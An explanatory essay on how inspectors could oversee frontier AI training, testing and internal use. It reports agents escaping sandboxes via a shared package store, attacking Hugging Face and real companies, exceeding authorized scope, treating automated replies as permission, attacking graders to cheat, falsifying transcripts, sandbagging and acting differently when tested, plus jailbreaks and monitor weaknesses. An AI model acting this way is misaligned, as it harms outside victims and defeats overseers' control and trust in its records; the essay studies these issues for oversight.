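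For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not affect any computer outside the test network. Three claims could support it: the network has no route to the internet, monitors will notice an attempt to find one, and staff can stop the model in time. Each needs evidence, such as the results of deliberate attacks on the network. The escape of September 20 would have disproved the first claim and shown which part of the argument needed repair.

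OpenAI's guidelines describe what it thinks the argument should cover. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have both people and AI agents review the training data, track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and keep unalterable records of the agents' actions. An urgent alert should pause the run automatically if necessary. Under the internal checks described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is sound.

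Evidence can also come from smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied models' behavior in smaller ones. An inspector could reasonably ask a developer to do the same before a large run, although a model may learn to do things at full scale that it never did in the smaller runs.

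By mid-November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also decided that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, a condition inspectors could check fairly easily.

A safety case is more useful than the FLOP limit in Article IV because the developer must explain what could go wrong in a particular run. A FLOP limit treats two runs of the same size alike, even if one teaches a model translation and the other teaches it hacking. But the people who approve the safety case work for the company that wants the run, and no outside body can refuse it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to pretraining or to later use of the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings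 behavior that nobody anticipated.

thezvi thinks that the guidelines would greatly improve current practice but that following all of them would still not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the method relies on listing risks. Inspectors would have the same difficulty, since they can check the evidence for every claim in the document and still miss a danger that its writers never thought of. They would also have no clear pass mark, and a company with good writers might get a weak case approved.

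Scher and Thiergart would prefer international approval of safety cases to a limit on computing power. They chose the limit as a stand-in because they thought researchers did not yet understand AI safety well enough to agree on what a sound safety case would contain. OpenAI's guidelines have brought that goal closer, but so far they are the work of one company, which also judges whether it has met them.

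### FLOP as a trigger

Even a rule based on safety cases must specify which training runs are large or advanced enough to need one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an IAEA-like authority for projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing. The MIRI draft used a computing threshold.

FLOP is a much better basis for a limit than danger because an inspector can estimate it before a run and check it against the number of chips and the time they were busy, which nobody can do with danger. Governments have used this kind of limit before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a number much harder to dispute than a word like "excessive".

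Computing is nevertheless a poor measure of danger. Better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations each year, and a single invention can speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, a run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold for the ban, could achieve what once took 10²⁴ FLOP.

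Reinforcement learning fits the threshold especially badly. The model produces much of its training material during the run by attempting tasks, so nobody can give inspectors "all training data" beforehand, only the tasks, the tools and the scoring rules. Whoever counts the operations must also decide whether to include those used to generate the model's attempts or only those used to update its weights. Above all, a short run that rewards a capable model for hacking may add more danger than a long one that teaches it to solve chemistry homework problems. OpenAI hopes to build later models by applying more reinforcement learning to the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it evidently expects this training to change a model's behavior, whatever its share of the total FLOP. A developer could also divide the work into many runs of less than 10²² FLOP each, unless the rules added up all the training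 a model had received.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can know that before training, so they limit the computing used to train it. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the level of the leading open models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold at once, for up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. Testing models from runs in the monitored band would also give early warning of any progress that the limits on research failed to stop, by showing how much ability a given amount of computing could produce.

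This is a good argument for treating FLOP as a reason to look more closely at a new model. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, even with the lower limit for further training, and the MIRI paper lists better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement it proposes.

OpenAI proposed another trigger on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests a series of capability thresholds, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before going past each one. It would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

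perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model reliably. The proposal builds on a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

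Perplexity is a closer measure of ability than FLOP, but it is harder to inspect. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. An international body could make figures comparable by running every model on the same secret text. The missed reasoning gains would be harder to fix. Because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers teach models to reason, perplexity would miss much the same gains as FLOP does.

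For reinforcement learning, the capability of the starting model is a more promising trigger for oversight. OpenAI took this approach in its August monitoring rule, which, according to Help Net Security, covers all reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model, however small the run. An international body could use FLOP to decide which new models need approval, then require a safety case for any substantial reinforcement learning on a model above a set level of ability. It would have to inspect many more runs, but it would not have to assume that small ones are harmless.

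### Who ordered the run

A misuse inspector at the same site would begin with the contract, to learn who is paying for the run, who will receive the weights, and what that customer intends to do with them. The inspector would examine the code and data mainly for evidence on these points. For example, if a shipping company had ordered the model but the data was full of military radar images, the inspector would want to talk to the company.

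Article IV does not expressly require a developer to name its customer or state a run's purpose, although the technical body can ask for more documents and would need to know the purpose before granting an exemption. Its thresholds would also miss much of what a misuse inspector would look for. By the rule of thumb above, retraining an open model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of weapons research takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in under an hour, and the run would have to be more than 200 times larger before it needed reporting.

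## Models before and after release

Once a developer has a trained model, inspectors would test it under either premise, but they would run different tests. A misuse inspector tests the model with a user who wants to do harm, to find out how much the model helps and whether its refusals hold. A loss-of-control inspector gives the model legitimate work and watches for actions that nobody requested. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, similarly treats the model's handling of harmful requests separately from destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions.

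A plain capability test is not enough to answer either question. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one that the UK's AISI published on December 1. AISI built a simulated company network and told models to take control of its research section. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

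Because AISI told the models to attack, the result does not show whether they would attack anything unasked. AISI also did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A capability test is still a sensible place to start, because a model that cannot break into a network is of little use to a hacker and unlikely to break into one by itself.

### How much a model helps

Some of the best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a laboratory study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the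 other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). By this measure, mid-2025 models gave no visible help.

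So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

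Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The range includes a slight hindrance, but it makes a tenfold increase very unlikely for models and users like these.

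An inspector who relied on expert opinion or a written test instead of two months in a laboratory would have been misled here. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of participants would finish with AI and 12 percent without. The models had done well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognize a wrong answer. Both groups of participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

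But inspectors cannot run such a trial before every release. The models changed even during this one. Participants got GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, every model they had tested was at least six months old. They warn against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk, because newer models and more practiced users may do better. An inspecting body could instead run a large trial every year or two and use it to find out which quicker tests predict how much a model really helps people. Smaller trials might also be informative if they counted how many steps people complete, not only how many people finish.

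### Whether refusals hold

The models in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much help a user gets without those safeguards. A misuse inspector must also find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

Users can reword a request that a model has refused. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance. A provider that monitors its accounts ought to notice 300 attempts, so inspectors should test refusals and account monitoring together.

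A *universal jailbreak* is an input that gets past a model's safeguards on many different dangerous requests, so an attacker who has one does not need hundreds of attempts. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A model that passes a refusal test has therefore resisted only the attacks known on that day. Inspectors who discover a new attack should disclose it only to the developer until the developer has a remedy.

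Refusal tests should also imitate attackers. The espionage group that used Claude Code disguised its attack as a series of small defensive tasks. A tester who openly asked for the whole attack might have seen the same model refuse and wrongly concluded that its safeguards were sound.

Models with open weights need a harder test because users can retrain them. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it. Inspectors should therefore try retraining the model themselves before the developer publishes the weights.

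### What a model does unasked

AISI drew on real incidents, including one in its own cyber testing in July 2026, to design a test for unrequested attacks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the real target uses. The researchers wanted to know how often a model would do this to an outside software project when its only assignment was a hacking exercise on a closed network.

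The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. In each, the instructions list the machines the agent may attack. The internet is not on the list, but a connection to it appears to be open. Most scenarios begin with a summary of the agent's earlier work on the exercise, in which every approach has failed. This let the researchers study a late stage of a long task without running all of it.

The scenarios are entirely simulated. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, generates the network's response to each command and can resume from an earlier point if it makes a mistake. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Other models graded the records, and people checked the grading. The researchers also switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this sort of activity, to see what the model itself would do.

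GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The figures include attempts that the project's simulated owner blocked. They could have been higher in longer runs, because Astra sometimes ran out of time while trying to create a false account.

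AISI designed the scenarios to elicit attacks, so these figures don't estimate how often the models attack in ordinary use. The difference between the models is therefore more informative than either percentage.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. In the ten scenarios that produced the most trouble in early testing, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Developers can easily add that sentence, but an 8 percent rate in these scenarios is still too high for them to rely on instructions alone.

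Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of the runs in those ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. Astra always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated the reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that the message was probably automatic. An agent that asks before exceeding its limits is easier to control, but only if someone answers, so inspectors should check what reply a developer's agents receive.

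Other developers' models also behave this way. *AI's alarming new skill*, in Axios (2026), reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated in cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI found that most models it tested sometimes carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

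When models stopped short of an attack, some reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, and others that it would run into practical obstacles. An inspector should give less credit to models that stopped for practical reasons, because a model that gives up when it cannot open an email account may go ahead once it can. However, AISI treats the stated reasons as only indicative, because many records contained a mixture of them and some were hard to interpret.

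### Use inside the laboratory

Outsiders usually cannot use a model before its release unless they steal it, so a check just before release comes in time to prevent most outside misuse. But by then the developer's own staff and software may have been using the model for months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research primer on internal deployment, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

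Developers have good commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a company whose models can do part of their work may pull further ahead of its competitors. Withholding its best model also hides how far ahead the company is.

A model in internal use may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and more access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build the next one. They also worry that a company could use models nobody outside knows about to accumulate power unnoticed. The second risk is misuse by insiders, and a check at release would miss both.

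Stix and colleagues had little direct evidence when they wrote this, and they acknowledge that outsiders knew very little about internal use. The case for early checks has since grown stronger. A body that tested only models about to go on sale would have had no reason to examine GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI dropped its release, whatever OpenAI went on to do with it internally.

The primer recommends that developers test a model for secret pursuit of its own goals before using it internally, and that they restrict who may use it and for what. One group inside the company would decide on internal use and another would supervise it. Before internal use began, developers would share a description of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards with selected government agencies. This last measure would be especially valuable to an international body, because inspectors cannot ask to test a model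 they don't know exists.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) show what such a test might look like. They placed four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and checked whether the models tried to sabotage safety research. This setting is much closer to internal use than a customer chat is.

Inspectors would still need to know when to come. A release has a date, but internal use can begin gradually, with a few engineers trying out a checkpoint. A rule could require the test before a model first gets access to the company's code or to any computer outside its test network. Developers would then have a definite event to report, and inspectors could check the report against the access records.

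### Who can examine a model

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access through an *API* (the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model) or by other technical means, and this can include access to source code.

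Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

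These powers fit checks at or after release better than checks on internal use. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express right to enter a laboratory. The Commission may still learn of a model early, because developers must notify it within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that they will reach it. The Act's introductory text exempts models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public release. It is therefore debatable whether the Commission could evaluate a powerful model that a company never sells.

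National institutes mostly depend on agreements with developers for access to models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic told AISI that no organization outside the United States had access to that model. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them.

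The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of October 11 that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

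Britain's difficulty lasted only a few weeks, but that is long enough to miss a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on September 22. An international body that relied on voluntary access could lose that access in the same way, probably when relations between governments were worst.

Inspectors can test a model with open weights without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI also has agreements with Germany and Australia and belongs to an international network that discusses how to measure AI systems. This cooperation could produce common tests, but it does not oblige any developer to submit a closed model.

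The MIRI draft treaty would create such an obligation. Scher and colleagues call the inspecting body the Coalition Technical Body, while the draft's 2025 web version calls it the ISIA. Under Article XIII of the web version, this body may require tests of any model from a declared training run within the treaty's limits. Its own officials would run the tests at its facilities or in a monitored data center. Governments might receive a summary of the results but would not get access to other countries' models without the owner's consent.

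That secrecy is necessary because a test can produce something dangerous. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reported them to V8's maintainers. A government that received the full record of such a test could keep the vulnerabilities for its own hackers. Article XIII would nevertheless let the head of the body share details with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

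Article XIII sets no pass mark for individual models because these reviews are meant to show whether the treaty's limits need revision. A body that allowed the largest training runs would also need rules for models that do badly.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose inspectors put a model through 500 runs and it never attempts an attack. Even if the runs perfectly resembled real work, the model could still have a small tendency to attack that they happened not to see. Statisticians use a simple rule for this case. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence

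true failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*.

If inspectors see no attacks in 500 runs, the upper limit on the attack rate is 0.6 percent. A developer that gave the model 100,000 similar tasks might then see as many as 600 attacks. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, inspectors would need 300,000 runs without an attack.

A developer can run tests on a larger scale, but the choice of situations matters as much as their number. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concluded that it was better at staying within its authorized scope. AISI's hacking scenarios gave the opposite result. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in most everyday programming but worse when a difficult exercise leaves it no permitted way forward.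 An inspector who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in the model.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and tests are hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

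AISI's simulation suggests that a model may behave worse when it detects a test, as well as better, which is the usual worry. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that the target was not real, and Souly and colleagues believe this may have caused some of the attacks. They still find the results concerning, because Astra often attacked when it was unsure whether the target was real, and because the attacks violated its instructions either way. They also doubt that its stated reasons were always the true ones. It once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when it had the correct 64.

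A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model attacks an out-of-scope target in a simulation, inspectors know that it will not always respect its limits. A model that does not attack may have recognized the test, and might behave differently elsewhere. Inspectors can reduce this doubt by building tests from records of real work and by checking whether the model behaves differently in runs where it mentions that it might be in a test.

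Test detection is probably less of a problem when people do the testing, as in the biology trial, because a real beginner's questions look like ordinary use. A model could still hide what it can do by deliberately giving poor answers, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A misuse test would then underestimate how much the model could help someone.

Clean test results also go out of date. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks with more computing power, so a model that fails a cyber test at release may pass it later even if its weights haven't changed. Tests go out of date quickly too. AISI had expected its newest cyber test to last for several months, but models solved it as soon as AISI tested them, according to the Turkish-language TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

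The same article reports OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. Extra safeguards should make misuse harder, but further training could unexpectedly change what a model does without being asked. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the weights they test and retest the model if the weights in use no longer match it.

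If the concern is loss of control, even a recent test of the right weights is not enough to clear a model. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly need defenses that do not depend on the model behaving well, such as closed test environments and monitoring. According to Help Net Security, AISI warns that these defenses may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. Inspectors would therefore have to test the defenses as well as the model.

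## Development practices inside laboratories

*Development practices* cover how a developer isolates tests, what it lets agents access, how it monitors them, whom it tells when something goes wrong, who can stop a run, and which research it pursues. A developer could register every chip, get permission for every training run and submit every model for testing, and still be careless about these practices. In the incidents that came to light in July 2026, companies were running lawful tests of their own models when several of these practices failed and the models broke into other organizations' computers.

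### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that should keep most of them away from the internet and from one another. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store, a program called Artifactory. The store could reach the internet, and many agents used the same login.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble to May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the files through the store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message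 board. By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet.

At the time, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. One of them, trained while the message board and the internet access existed, later did most of the damage. In July, OpenAI tested this model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which agents must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Between July 11 and 13, agents taking this test broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

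OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble well before the attack. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
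| June 27 | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had crashed the store and held administrator rights in it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity involving the store's access rights | OpenAI stopped the test that day and connected it to Hugging Face the next |

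Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The record of June 27 supports Axios. The responders already knew that agents were communicating through an unauthorized channel, so they did not need hindsight to stop the run.

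The test itself pushed agents toward cheating. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also taught the agents that cheating could be rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

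Monitoring was also weak. OpenAI had software that scanned its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had used it mainly on agents that helped staff write code, and less on research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this breach, so they may be less effective against a different kind of incident.

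An inspector would have needed the alert records, the network settings and an account from whoever was on call on June 27. The inspector would also have wanted to know who had the authority to stop the test, and whether that person had learned what the team saw in May.

OpenAI's new procedures would be fairly easy to check. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Inspectors could plant harmless signs of an escape in a test and time the response. On July 11, more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and the first command that agents ran on them. Staff could have prevented the worse part of the attack by responding within an hour, but only if the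 monitor had raised the alarm.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

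Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, the machines were online, so the models could reach the internet without having to escape. When a search for the simulated target led to real systems, the models mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

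Three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognized at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

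Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is a fair description of how the attacks began, since a closed connection would have prevented them all. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was a real company. An inspector who accepted Anthropic's description might check only the network settings, although the same model could reach a real system again in another test or in a customer's office.

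Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet before testing began, watching the logs during the tests, or reading the records more thoroughly afterward. Nobody else had reported the problem, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so inspectors cannot rely on victims to report them.

Random sampling, which works well for finding large numbers of missing chips, would not have helped much either. An inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding even one of the six. A 95 percent chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. Inspectors would therefore have to search complete sets of records by machine, or check that the developer does so.

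### Testing contractors

Irregular was testing other companies' models too. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organizations. An inspecting body that visited only the developers would have had to find the same fault separately at each of the three companies.

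According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. It had checked whether any real company shared the name of its fictional company, but missed a little-known website. Irregular says that attacks on real systems occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software could not pick out these attacks because all the behavior in a hacking test is suspicious.

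That last difficulty is a reason to check the network before the test, when nothing suspicious should be happening. An expert quoted by Semafor called this a matter of basic control measures. The head of Gray Swan, another testing firm, thought the industry probably needed new best practices. Both can be right, since better habits would have closed Irregular's open connection, while OpenAI's agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

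The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular never said how many incidents there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that Irregular's account gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and included no criteria for outsiders to judge them. Inspectors could demand all of this information. They would also need the agreement between the developer and the contractor, to see who was supposed to close the connection and who was supposed to be watching. Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, so a regulator in one country might not be able to get all the records.

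Government testers need the same scrutiny. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Britain's AISI began a hacking test with internet access deliberately enabled so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and it contained the activity within about an hour.

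AISI named the models, gave the times of the detections and promised an independent review. It said its investigation had found no harm. The Record contrasts this openness with Irregular's account. AISI also responded much faster than OpenAI had earlier that month. An international body that tested models itself would run the same risk, and it would need outsiders to inspect its test networks.

Internet access makes some tests more realistic, because real attackers use it. Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely until it has a new procedure, according to Semafor. OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and the conditions for stopping a test. Inspectors could allow such access but require a written reason for it and a person to watch the connection.

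### METR's inquiry

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an inspection after an AI incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

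OpenAI supplied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The investigators had planned to stay for two days and had at first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

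To check whether the new set of transcripts was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message board activity. Nuclear inspectors do a similar check when they compare a plant's books with its stock, but here both the messages and the transcripts came from the company under investigation.

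METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR's more precise account, many had already worked out how to produce the required flags but expected an automated grader to check whether they had done so honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack would not have helped them even to cheat.

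This difference affects what needs fixing, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them from deceiving the grader.

The most important finding for inspectors is that some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases it identified were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, inspectors can no longer assume that only people falsify a laboratory's records, and developers should keep a copy where agents cannot reach it.

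METR's access had serious limits. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The June 27 decision to let the run continue fell within the dates, but the questions did not cover it because METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or response. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

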